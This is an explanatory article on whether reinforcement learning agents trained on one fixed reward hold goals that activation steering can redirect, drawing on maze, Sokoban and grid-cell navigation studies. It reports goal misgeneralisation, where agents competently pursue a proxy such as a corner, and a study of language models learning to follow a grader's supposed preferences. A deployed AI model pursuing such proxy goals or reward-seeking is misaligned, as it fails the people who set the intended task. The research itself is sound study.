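# Redirectable goal representations in reinforcement learning agents trained on one fixed reward

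## Rewards, policies and activations

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a maze or a puzzle. A scoring rule turns what happens there into numbers called rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Many agents learn under one fixed scoring rule. For example, an agent might earn rewards only for reaching a piece of cheese and have no input for specifying another destination.

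Researchers have nevertheless redirected some of these agents. A neural network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an observation into an action. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) changed one activation in a maze agent while it ran, without retraining it, and the agent often ignored the cheese and walked to a spot they had chosen. The effect is easy to see, but it is harder to say what the edit altered. It might be the agent's estimate of where the cheese is, its planned moves, its choice among several destinations, or its goal.

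### Episodes, rewards and training

The maze agent is a convenient example because its task is simple. An episode is one attempt at one maze. At every step, the agent receives a 64 × 64 colour image of the maze and takes one of five actions: up, down, left, right or nothing. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of +10 and ends the episode, and a new maze then begins. The policy is the rule that turns each observation into a probability for each action. Here the policy is a neural network, so it is called the policy network. It has about 3.5 million weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

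Training aims at more than the next reward. The quantity that matters is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In a worked example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent 15 steps away and 0.84 to one 17 steps away. Shorter routes therefore score better even where the rule does not explicitly reward speed. The value function V(s) gives the average return from situation s if the agent keeps following its current policy.

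The maze agent came from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who used an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. PPO is model-free: it builds no simulator of the maze in which to try out moves beforehand, and learns only from episodes that the agent has played. It trains the policy, or "actor", together with a "critic" that estimates the value function. The agent first plays a batch of episodes. For each action, the algorithm then compares the return that followed with the return that the critic had predicted, and the difference is the action's advantage, A_t. Finally it shifts the weights θ, roughly in proportion to

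A_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | o_t),

where π_θ(a_t | o_t) is the probability that the policy gave to action a_t on observation o_t. The gradient ∇_θ points in the direction that makes this action likelier. An action that turned out better than expected becomes more probable, and one that turned out worse becomes less so. PPO also restrains how far any one batch can move the policy. The maze networks went through 200 million steps of this, on 100,000 randomly generated mazes.

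The reward enters that procedure only through A_t, which the training code computes outside the policy network. The essay *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* has an analogy for this. People tend to picture a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits; a closer picture is a breeder who keeps the dogs that sit, while no dog ever gets a biscuit. When training ends the weights stop changing and the critic has no more work to do. The finished maze policy takes in an image and puts out five probabilities. Someone could delete the scoring code and the agent would move exactly as before. (Some diagrams, including one in *Reinforcement Learning*, place the computation of reward inside the agent. That is a different convention, and it does not describe the maze agent.)

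We therefore cannot infer an agent's aim directly from its reward rule. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about model-free methods such as PPO, adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training episode, training favours agents that reach red objects as much as agents that reach the goal.

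Some systems do have information about how they are rewarded. In the navigation agent that Banino (2018) described, the designers fed the most recent reward and the previous action into the policy network. The reward input could indicate that the agent had just arrived somewhere rewarding, though it did not include the rule for assigning rewards. Large language models can also form beliefs about how their developers grade them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of an OpenAI model on invented documents about what its grader preferred, and the later checkpoints followed the supposed preference more than the early ones. A network that has only processed pictures of mazes has no comparable source of information about its training.

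### What stays fixed and what varies

A fixed reward is a rule that stays the same while almost everything else can change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward separately from what changes. A reward function R assigns a number to each transition from one state to the next. A "level" specifies details such as the layout and starting position, and a separate probability distribution determines which levels occur. Each episode uses a new level, but R stays the same.

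In the maze, the agent always receives 10 points for reaching the cheese, while the walls and the position of the cheese vary. Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, also has a fixed reward and varying levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), the agent lost 0.1 points per step, gained 1 point for each box placed on a marked square, lost 1 point if the box came off, and gained 10 points for finishing the level. These rewards stayed the same across 900,000 training levels. Banino's agent received 10 points each time it reached the goal, in multi-room mazes whose layout, wall textures and goal position were new in every episode.

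In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, another common setup, the agent receives its goal g as an extra input. The policy becomes π(a | s, g), the reward also depends on g, and designers can redirect the agent by supplying a different g. The maze and Sokoban agents have no such input. But when the cheese moves between episodes, a policy that reliably reaches it must respond to its position. Since the image affects the action only through the activations, they must carry some information about that position, even though nobody designed a place for it.

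### Inside the network

Weights are fixed after training, while activations are computed anew for each observation. In an image-processing network, most activations are in convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters, which are blocks of weights, across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel, whose positions roughly match positions in the picture. About halfway through the maze network, a layer has 128 channels of 16 × 16, or 32,768 activations, for a maze drawn on a 25 × 25 grid. Each activation therefore corresponds to a patch of maze about one and a half squares wide. An experimenter can use this rough correspondence to choose a spot in the maze and find the matching activation to change.

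The maze network is feedforward, so it computes each move from the current image alone. To keep it heading somewhere new, an experimenter must repeat the edit at every step. The Sokoban network is recurrent, so it keeps a set of activations, its recurrent state, from one step to the next and combines them with each new observation. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, three layers run three times for every move and together store 192 numbers for each square of the board. This state can preserve information the network computed several moves earlier and the effect of an edit.

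### Reading activations with probes

Researchers often study what activations contain by training a probe, a simple and usually linear model that predicts a chosen fact from them. They record activations from many episodes, label each record with that fact, and fit the probe to the labels. If the probe predicts well on new episodes, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple model can extract. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain. They add that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude when they find that information is present.

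A probe can succeed by using information that the network itself does not use. The original image contains the position of every wall, and much of that information survives into later layers whether or not anything downstream depends on it. A probe may also compute the answer itself from simpler features, a risk that the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) raises for complex probes. Linear probes reduce this risk but do not remove it. For example, where a corridor allows only one way forward, a probe that has picked up the walls could predict the agent's route without detecting whatever the network uses to choose it.

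Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether a probe that predicts an agent's moves can also be used to change them. One of their probes took the 192 stored numbers at a square and predicted which way the agent would next leave that square, or that it would never go there. The probe scored 72 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. They then edited the activations to change the probe's prediction, and the agent's move changed to match in about 7% of cases. The figure rose to about 21% when they counted a case as a success if the edit worked for any of the alternative directions. These results show that good prediction is poor evidence of control. The network may still use the information the probe reads, since the edits touched only one square and, as the researchers point out, activations elsewhere on the board still contradicted them.

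### Changing activations

Activation steering means altering activations while the network runs and leaving its weights alone. The crudest version sets a number by hand, as Mini and colleagues did in the maze. They also tried adding a difference between two runs. If a_with denotes the activations for a maze with cheese and a_without those for the same maze without it, the edited activations are

a′ = a + α(a_with − a_without),

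and a negative α subtracts whatever the presence of cheese had added. A probe can supply the direction of an edit too. Suppose a linear probe scores activations h by the product h · p. To raise that score to a threshold τ with the smallest possible change, Taufeeque and colleagues used

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) max(0, τ − h · p),

which does nothing if the score is already high enough. The size of the edit needs tuning. Weak edits had no effect on the Sokoban agent, and very strong ones made it act at random.

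Resampling lets the experimenter replace activations without making up values. The experimenter runs the network on maze B, saves the activations of certain channels, and substitutes them for the same channels' activations while the network processes maze A. If those channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, while activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were there. Comparing the two cases is necessary because maze B also has different walls, and the substitution transfers any information about walls in those channels.

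This technique is called activation patching, and it is common in work on language models. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower leads a model to "Paris", and one about the Colosseum leads it to "Rome". If copying an activation from the first run into the second moves the answer towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the change in that context. A null result is harder to interpret, because a second copy of the information may have kept the old answer in place. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists such duplicate circuits among the main hazards of patching, along with correlated variables and combinations of activations that the network never produces by itself. All of these apply to the maze and Sokoban experiments, where an agent that changes course may be responding to something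 other than what the experimenter meant to edit.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they then varied its position, the agents still navigated competently to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent under changed conditions still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to optimise something other than the intended reward. Mini and colleagues examined a network trained with cheese anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. It had learned both "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese", and it headed for the corner in some mazes and the cheese in others.

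An agent that lacks the capability to succeed gets stuck or wanders instead. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) excludes such failures from its definition, which applies beyond reinforcement learning, by requiring that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new conditions. Training does not rule out the wrong goal because, as long as the cheese is in the corner, going to the cheese and going to the corner take the same moves and earn the same reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy with the wrong goal can still be nearly optimal in training if the levels that would expose it are rare enough.

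The critic's values do not reliably show what the policy pursues. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent on a game in which the coin was always against the wall at the right end of the level. When they made that wall permeable, the critic assigned its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, but the actor ran through it in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached it. Training on one reward had produced an actor and a critic that favoured different things, neither of them the coin.

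These definitions concern behaviour. An agent "appears to optimise" the corner if its movements fit that description, whatever happens inside it, so a clear case of goal misgeneralisation leaves open whether the network contains anything worth calling a goal. The answer affects what engineers can edit. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one component that predicts outcomes and another that scores them. If the scoring is biased, better prediction only makes the agent more effective at the wrong thing. But engineers could keep such an agent's skill and inspect or replace its aim. A network trained under one fixed reward need not be divided in this way. If skill and aim are the same computation, "its goal" may only be a summary of how the agent behaves, and there may be nothing inside to edit.

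## What counts as a goal and what counts as redirecting it

Whether a network contains a goal that someone could edit depends partly on what "goal" means. Researchers use the word to mean the place an agent is heading, the moves that will take it there, whatever makes it choose one destination over another, or the standing rule about what it seeks. An edit can change one of these without changing the others.

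In an invented example, an agent stands on square 5 of a corridor with nine squares, numbered from left to right. At each step it can move one square left or right, or stay put. Reaching a piece of cheese earns 10 points and ends the episode, and this rule never changes.

### Target, plan, evaluation and objective

Suppose the cheese appears on a different square in each episode. The best move then depends on where the cheese is, so a network that does well must compute the cheese's position c from the image and compare it with the agent's own position x. If c > x the agent goes right, and if c < x it goes left. With the cheese on square 8, the agent goes right. If an experimenter finds the activation that carries c and changes it from 8 to 2, the agent turns left and walks to square 2. (A network could get by with less, by computing only which side the cheese is on. An edit could then turn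 the agent round but could not make it stop at square 2.)

Now suppose the cheese is on square 9 in every episode. "Always go right" earns the full reward, so the network doesn't need to represent the cheese's position. An experimenter can still make "left" more probable, but the agent will then walk to the end wall, because there is no cheese position to set to 2. Neither intervention turns "seek cheese" into "seek keys", because the first agent still follows its old rule with a false position and the second has no rule about cheese to alter.

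The *target* is the place or object the agent is heading for in the current episode, here square 8. After an edit to the target, the rest of the network should produce the new moves without further intervention. An edit that merely favours "left" would fail if the agent started on square 1 and the new target were square 2, because the agent would have to go right.

A *plan* is a represented sequence of future moves, here right, right, right. An agent can have a target without a plan, because the rule that compares c with x gives only one move at a time. Changing the first move of the plan to "left" takes the agent to square 4. If the target is still square 8 and the network recomputes its plan there, the agent turns back.

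The *evaluation* is whatever in the network makes the agent choose one plan or target over another. Suppose there is cheese on squares 3 and 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the nearer piece is worth 9 points to the agent and the farther one 8.1, so it goes to square 3. An edit that adds 2 points to the farther piece's score sends the agent to square 8 instead, but it is still seeking cheese. Doubling both scores would not change the behavior of an agent that always chooses the higher-scoring piece. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that such numbers have meaning only through the order of preference they express, and that many sets of numbers express the same order. A network may also have no scores, only a shortcut such as "take the nearer piece".

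The *objective* is the rule for what the agent seeks across episodes, here "reach cheese". Changing it to "reach keys" would send the agent to the keys wherever they are, even in layouts the experimenter had never seen. This only works if the network can locate keys, and training that never rewarded keys may not have taught it to. Abel and Ho regard this flexibility as central to goals, which they describe as representations that combine with knowledge of the world to control behaviour. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch.

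Goals can be combined, but Abel and Ho show that combining behaviours does not have the same effect. Averaging the action probabilities of an agent heading for square 2 and an agent heading for square 8 gives equal chances of moving left and right at square 5, so the resulting agent wavers back and forth. An agent that had both goals would visit one square and then the other.

### One edit or a new one every time

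An experimenter could make the agent reach the keys every time without changing its objective. Before each episode, they would look up where the keys are and write that number over the cheese's position. The agent might appear to seek keys, but the experimenter would be the one finding them, and the agent would go back to cheese once the experimenter stopped supplying positions.

Let f(o) be the cheese position that the network computes from observation o. A fresh edit replaces f(o) with a number k, which the experimenter chooses for that episode. A lasting edit replaces the function f with another function g, which finds the keys in any observation. To test which kind of edit they have, experimenters can fix the edit, then generate new levels and see whether it still works.

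Whether an edit counts as redirecting a goal depends on whether the network or the experimenter supplies the information about the new target, not on how often the editing code runs. In a feedforward network, the code has to repeat any edit to activations at every step, but this is still one edit if it adds the same numbers each time without using information about the level.

### Has the edit changed a belief or a want?

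When the agent in the corridor turns left, the edit may have changed what it wants or where it believes that thing is. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) describes belief-like states as defining which states of the world are most probable, and desire-like states as defining which are most valuable. Here, "wants" and "believes" refer only to these roles, which numbers in a network can play without the network having a mind.

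The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1991) argues in *How to read minds in behavior* that watching an agent is not enough to identify its goal, because we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. Otherwise, we can explain any behaviour by almost any desire if we also assume a suitable belief. For example, we could say that an animal screamed because it wanted to eat an eagle and thought the scream would kill the eagle.

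In the corridor, suppose the agent goes to the square s with the highest p(s) × v(s), where p(s) is the represented probability that the cheese is there and v(s) is the value of finding it there. Square 8 scores 0.9 × 10 = 9, and square 2 scores 0.1 × 10 = 1. Raising either the probability for square 2 to 1 or its value to 100 increases its score to 10, so the agent turns left in both cases.

The maze experiments can be read as changing either the network's beliefs or its desires. Mini and colleagues write that the edited network behaves as if the cheese were elsewhere, which describes a changed belief, but they also write that they steered which goals the policy pursued, which sounds like a changed desire.

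Bennett offers three ways to narrow the choice of beliefs and desires we attribute to an animal. We can tie its beliefs to what it could learn through its senses, assume that its basic desires stay fairly constant, and look for a single piece of information that it puts to several uses. The third method still works for an edited network, but the first two help little, because the edit is meant to separate a represented fact from the observation or to change a preference abruptly. Bennett could dismiss animals whose desires change unpredictably, since evolution has produced none, but an experimenter can quickly make such an agent.

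We can apply it by adding a lamp to the corridor. Cheese is worth 10 points, as before, when the lamp is off and -10 points when it is on. An agent trained on both conditions approaches the cheese when the lamp is off and moves away from it when the lamp is on, so the agent uses the cheese's position in two opposite ways. The table shows the agent's first move from square 5 after various edits.

| What the experimenter does | Cheese on 8, lamp off | Cheese on 8, lamp on | Cheese on 2, lamp off |
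|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | right | left | left |
| Sets the cheese's position to 2 | left | right | left |
| Makes square 2 attractive, whatever is on it | left | left | left |
| Reverses the value of cheese | left | right | right |

When the cheese is on square 8 and the lamp is off, all three edits turn the agent left, so that situation alone can't distinguish them. Across three situations, each edit produces a different pattern of behavior. Only the edit to the position makes the agent run from an empty square when the lamp comes on.

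Rival accounts sometimes predict the same behaviour in every test anyone has thought of. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes such a case. Dogs that had received shocks they could not control later failed to escape from shocks they could have ended. Psychologists long held that the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. A second account is that passivity could be the default response to prolonged shock, which animals with some control learn to suppress. Decades of shock experiments fitted both accounts, but an intervention in the brain distinguished them. While rats were turning a wheel to end their shocks, Amat and colleagues silenced the brain region thought to suppress passivity. A day later, in a new task, these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, as the second account predicted.

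Researchers can also decode the facts a network represents and check whether its behaviour makes sense given those facts. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that they told to move to a goal square on grids drawn in text. They trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, then calculated the best move on the reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the agent's failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of those matches will be due to chance, because the agent had only four moves to choose from. On most grids, the agent's moves also fitted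 the real layout better than the reconstructed one, so the probe recovered only a rough version of whatever was guiding the agent.

The same method would help interpret an edited agent. If the decoded cheese position changes to square 2 and the agent also goes there, the edit has changed something like a belief. If the decoded position stays at square 8 while the agent walks to square 2, the edit has probably acted on a later stage of the computation.

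Editing how the network represents a place can change where an agent goes, even when the goal has its own input. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent that moves towards states whose internal representation resembles that of its goal. The researchers left the goal unchanged but gave one patch of a four-room environment the same representation as the goal. The agent often detoured into the patch, even in episodes where it went on to reach the true goal.

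### The outcome-devaluation test

Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats. A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or out of a habit formed in training, in which the sight of the lever triggers the press and the food no longer plays a part. The outcome-devaluation test, which Adams and Dickinson helped develop, distinguishes these causes by changing the food's value to the rat after training.

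The review *Investigating habits* describes an early version of this test by Adams. Rats first learned to press a lever for a food reward. The experimenter then paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats had an aversion to it. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it produced nothing, and rats with moderate training pressed less. Withholding the food is essential because otherwise a rat could press, receive the food, dislike it and learn on the spot to press less. Without the food, a rat that presses less must be using what it already knows, which is that the lever used to produce this food and that the food is now bad.

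Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze*, ran a test that closely resembles the two corridors. Their rats always started from the same arm of a T-shaped maze and found chocolate pellets at the end of the same side arm. A rat could succeed by going to a place or by making the same turn each time, much as "go to the cheese" and "always go right" coincide when the cheese never moves. To tell these apart, the researchers released each rat from the opposite side, where the old turn led to the wrong place. After an hour of eating ordinary food, 14 of 24 rats went to the old place and 10 made the old turn. After an hour of eating the chocolate pellets, 6 went to the place and 18 made the turn. The researchers conclude that going to the place depended on the current value of the pellets and that the turn was a habit. They think it unlikely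 that the rats were just avoiding the place where the unwanted pellets would be, because the same rats had shown no equally strong preference for that place when they still wanted the pellets.

*Hierarchical Action Control* defines an action as goal-directed if it responds both to changes in the value of its consequences and to changes in whether the action causes them. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes pigeons that fail the second requirement. A pigeon pecks at a visual signal that has always come before food, and the experimenter then changes the rule so that each peck cancels the food. Pecking dies away, the signal once more comes before food, and the pigeon starts pecking again, sometimes in an endless cycle. The pigeon pecks when the signal predicts food and shows no sign of understanding that pecking cancels it.

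A negative result needs careful interpretation because, as Heyes and Dickinson point out, the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. For example, making rats thirsty should change how much they want sugar water, but it changes their behaviour only if they have drunk sugar water while thirsty before. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that a weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits.

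The test does not transfer easily to an agent trained on one fixed reward. The maze agent has no hunger and no input indicating what cheese is worth. Changing the scoring rule would matter only if training resumed, which would allow the relearning that the test is designed to exclude. The lamp corridor is closer to the original test, since switching on the lamp devalues the cheese. But an agent trained with the lamp in that corridor could have learned a separate response to each combination of lamp and position. For a proper equivalent, the experimenter would teach the agent the lamp's meaning in another task, then switch the lamp on in the corridor for the first time, with no further training. Otherwise, the experimenter has to find a represented value inside the network and lower it directly, and a network trained with only one value for cheese may not represent that value at all.

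### What a convincing experiment would show

For plans, Taufeeque and colleagues set out a precise standard. A plan is a sequence of future actions, and a network *causally represents* it if some simple model m, such as a linear probe, meets two conditions. Write z_t for the network's activations now, s_k for a possible later state of the game, and a_k for the action the agent takes there. The conditions are:

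1. Prediction: a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k), with sufficient accuracy on average over later times k > t.
2. Causality: when an experimenter modifies z_t, the plan changes according to m, so that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) still holds.

In the corridor, m might output "right" for squares 5, 6 and 7. If an experimenter edits the activations so that m outputs "left" for square 5, and the agent then goes left from there, the second condition holds in that case. The network that always goes right meets the first condition trivially, because a model that always outputs "right" predicts every move correctly. The network fails the second condition because no edit can change that model's output. A similar pair of conditions works for targets, with m outputting the square where the agent will end up.

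The definition does not specify what counts as "sufficient accuracy" or require the agent to behave sensibly after the edit. A fuller checklist for claims of redirection has six items.

The information should be *readable* by a probe and *causal*, meaning that changing it should change behaviour in the direction the new value implies, and more than an equally large edit elsewhere would. The information used to predict the Sokoban agent's moves was readable but not causal, and the grid world gave a similar result. There, Arghal and colleagues' probe correctly labelled the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, though it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. But when they replaced activations at the kind of positions the probe read, one layer at a time, the agent's behaviour did not change.

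*Competence preserved* means that the agent pursues the new target about as well as it would pursue one it had found by itself. The natural baseline is the unedited agent's performance when the real cheese is moved to the new square. Schulz and Scheuber also recommend checking unrelated abilities to rule out general damage. In the corridor, the agent should walk from square 5 to square 2 in three moves and stop. Setting off to the left is weak evidence, because the first move is the same for every target from 1 to 4.

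An experiment needs to test a wide range of new targets and starting points, because an edit that works only for squares 8 and 9 may be strengthening a habit of going right. It should include some targets that training made unlikely, and report the failures.

Edited activations should stay within their normal range. Mini and colleagues set one activation to +5.5, a value they chose by trying various sizes on one maze, and this may make later layers behave in ways they otherwise never would. Even with activations copied from a real episode, one part of the network may represent "cheese on 2" while another still represents "cheese on 8". Heyes and Dickinson recommend testing in unusual situations, where a well-adapted habit no longer looks rational. This is in some tension with keeping activations normal, but experimenters can do both by changing the maze and leaving the activations within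 their usual range.

Finally, the edit should have a *lasting effect*. Schulz and Scheuber sort induced states by whether they survive a fresh start, and only a change in the weights survives one unaided. Edits to activations have two weaker requirements. The same edit should work in every episode and, in a recurrent network, its effect should continue after the edit stops. An edit that fails the second requirement can be informative. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped imposing a poor plan on their Sokoban agent, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. An agent should behave this way if the edit changed its plan but left intact whatever produces its plans.

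## Navigation agents with an input for the goal

A goal is easiest to redirect when the agent has a separate input for it. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, built an agent that searches for an unmarked goal. The agent stores a numerical code for the place where it last found the goal and uses this code to find its way back. When the researchers replaced the code with one for another place, the agent went there instead.

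### A network that tracks position

The agent contains two recurrent networks, which the researchers trained in different ways. The first, the grid network, works out where the agent is by adding up its movements, as a person might when crossing a dark room. This is called path integration.

The researchers first trained this network by itself, on the simulated movements of a rat in a box 2.2 metres square. At each step, the network received the rat's forward speed and rate of turning. It was trained to output the activity of 256 artificial "place cells", each most active near one spot in the box, and 12 "head-direction cells", each most active when the rat faced a particular way. This was supervised learning, in which the training code supplies the right answer at every step and there is no reward. After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's estimate of position was off by 16 cm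 on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network.

The network has a layer of 512 units just before its outputs. Banino and colleagues trained it with dropout, switching off a random half of these units at every step. By the end of training, 129 of the units resembled grid cells, which are neurons in the mammalian brain that fire at many places, arranged in a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Other units responded to walls or to the direction the rat was facing. When the researchers retrained the network 100 times, an average of 23% of units were grid-like. No grid-like units appeared without dropout.

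They then put a version of this network, with 256 units in that layer, into the navigation agent, where occasional visual input helped correct its estimates. The activity of the whole layer is the agent's "grid code" for its current position, although only about a fifth of the layer's units are grid-like.

### How two position codes give a direction

A single grid cell cannot identify a place because it fires at many places, arranged in a lattice. Grid cells whose lattices have different spacings can together identify a place, and comparing their combined activity for two places gives the route between them.

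The corridor with nine squares shows how this works in one dimension. Suppose one group of cells repeats its activity every 4 squares and another every 5. The code for position x is then the pair of remainders

(x mod 4, x mod 5).

An agent on square 5 has the code (1, 0), and a goal on square 8 has the code (0, 3). Subtracting the first code from the second and wrapping negative numbers round gives (3, 3). The only displacement between −8 and +8 with those remainders is +3, so the goal is three squares to the right. If someone replaces the goal's code with (2, 2), the code for square 2, the difference becomes (1, 2). Only −3 fits, so the goal now appears to be three squares to the left.

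These two groups distinguish 20 positions with nine cells, whereas a code with one cell per place would need 20. On a floor, the same comparison gives a displacement along each of two axes, Δx and Δy. The distance to the goal is then √(Δx² + Δy²), and the ratio of the two displacements, with their signs, gives the direction. Neuroscientists call this vector-based navigation. In *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Kumaran and colleagues, 2018), a shorter account of the work, the agent does this by storing the code at the goal, comparing it with the current code and heading along the resulting vector. The agent's second network had to learn to use the two codes, because nobody programmed the subtraction.

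### What the designers built and what reward taught

The second network chooses the actions. At each step it receives features of the current image, the latest reward, the previous action, the current grid code and the goal grid code. The goal code is all zeros until the agent first reaches the goal. After that, the system sets it to the grid code from the agent's most recent arrival there.

The goal stays in the same place during an episode. After each arrival, the agent reappears at a random spot and has to find its way back to the goal, as many times as it can in 90 seconds. In an open arena, the trained agent averaged 289 points per episode, or about 29 arrivals at 10 points each.

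Reward did not shape the position code, because Banino and colleagues trained the two networks separately and the errors that adjusted the action network never reached the grid network. The designers decided what information to store about the goal, when to store it and where to send it. Reinforcement learning only taught the action network how to use the codes it received.

### The substitution test

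To test whether the goal code controls where the agent goes, the researchers froze the weights of an agent trained in the open arena. After its sixth arrival at the goal, they replaced the goal code with the grid code from a random point it had visited. The agent went straight to that point and circled there, although no goal was there. Rats behave similarly in the Morris water maze, a pool with a hidden platform, when the experimenter removes the platform.

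This is good evidence that the edit changed the target. The agent produced the new route by itself. It also stayed near the new place, so the edit did more than favour one direction of movement. The grid network had itself produced the pattern used as the false code, so the action network did not receive an unnatural input. But Banino and colleagues give no success rate for the test, and they ran it only in an arena without internal walls.

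Other experiments suggest that the agent can find new routes to its usual goal. In one maze, only one of five doors was open until the agent first reached the goal, and then all five opened. The agent mostly switched to the doors that gave a more direct route. The researchers did not give the agent a false goal code in this test, so it is unclear how well it would reach a substituted target behind walls.

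The swap did not change the objective, since the agent still returned to whichever place the goal code specified. One could equally describe the swap as giving the agent a false belief about where it had last found the goal.

### Three further lines of evidence

Banino and colleagues also trained an agent without the goal code. It averaged 123 points, close to the 112 of a standard agent with no grid network. Because this agent still received its current position code and the latest reward, and had a recurrent memory, it could have learned to store the position code whenever a reward arrived and so built its own record of the goal. Its low score suggests that it did not learn to do this well. This is only weak evidence that such a record does not form by itself, because the training procedure carried errors back through only 100 steps, which may have made long-term storage hard to learn.

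Next, the researchers tested whether the action network represented the distance and direction of the goal. They fitted linear probes to its activations and tested them on the period shortly after the agent first reached the goal, when it had a goal code but had not had time to learn a route. The probes could decode both quantities. The correlation between predicted and true values was higher than in a comparison agent that used place cells, by 0.17 for distance and 0.22 for direction. When the probes were less accurate, the agent tended to home in on the goal less accurately, but this correlation was weak (about 0.22). The researchers did not edit the decoded distance or direction, so these results show that the network contained this information but not how it used it.

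Finally, Banino and colleagues tested whether the grid-like units mattered more than others. They used an agent trained with a random fifth of its goal code silenced, so that losing part of the code would not make it fail completely. Silencing the most grid-like quarter of the units in the goal code gave an average score of 126.1. Silencing a random quarter, while sparing units strongly tuned to direction, gave 152.5. Silencing 64 units that fired in several irregular patches, a closer comparison, gave 151.7. The grid-like units therefore contributed more than the others, but the difference was modest. The researchers suggest that training with an incomplete code made the agent robust to the damage.

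### What the agent shows about fixed rewards

The agent's reward was fixed, but the goal moved between episodes, so the agent could not succeed by learning one route. This gave it a reason to use information about the current goal, which the designers supplied through a dedicated input.

This setup differs slightly from ordinary goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which someone outside the agent specifies the goal. Here the agent's own arrival determines the goal code. But the action network still receives that code as an input, like the camera image, so the substitution test changed an input rather than something the network had computed. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can teach a network to use a goal input competently, but not that training on one fixed reward creates a goal representation that the designers did not provide.

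### The dispute over grid-like units

Researchers have disputed whether grid-like units arise from the task of tracking position or from how modellers set it up. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to do path integration, varying the architecture, the training settings and the form of the output. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 cm. Few developed grid-like units, even though a network counted as a possible success if just one unit scored highly enough.

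The form of the output made the biggest difference. Networks that output coordinates or simple bumps of place-cell activity did not develop grids. Grids appeared only when each output cell had a ring of suppressed activity around its bump, and only with particular settings. Real place cells have no such ring. The width of the bump also determined the spacing of the grid, so by choosing the width, the modeller had chosen the spacing in advance.

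Banino's network had simple bumps as its outputs but also used dropout. Schaeffer and colleagues found no grids in that set-up once they removed dropout, which agrees with Banino's original result. They also cite Sorscher and colleagues, who had found the hexagonal patterns in Banino's network indistinguishable from smoothed random noise. If so, the network resembled a brain less closely than the count of 129 grid-like units suggests.

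Sorscher and colleagues, whose models used outputs with suppressive rings, replied to the criticism. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) then argued that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the dispute and take a middle position. They think the brain could use the right settings, so the need for careful tuning is not fatal. They find the suppressive rings a more serious problem. In their view, path integration explains why grid cells come in groups with shifted copies of the same lattice, but it is not enough on its own. Models produce several such groups when they also have to encode position precisely, in a form that a nonlinear decoder can read, and keep their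 activity low and nonnegative.

The substitution test does not depend on who is right in this dispute. A comparison agent that received place-cell activity for its current position and its goal, instead of grid codes, still averaged 238 points in the open arena, so a goal input can evidently work with more than one kind of code. The dispute matters more for claims about what emerges from training, because choices that seem like technical details can determine which representations a network develops.

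### Maps in the memory of blind agents

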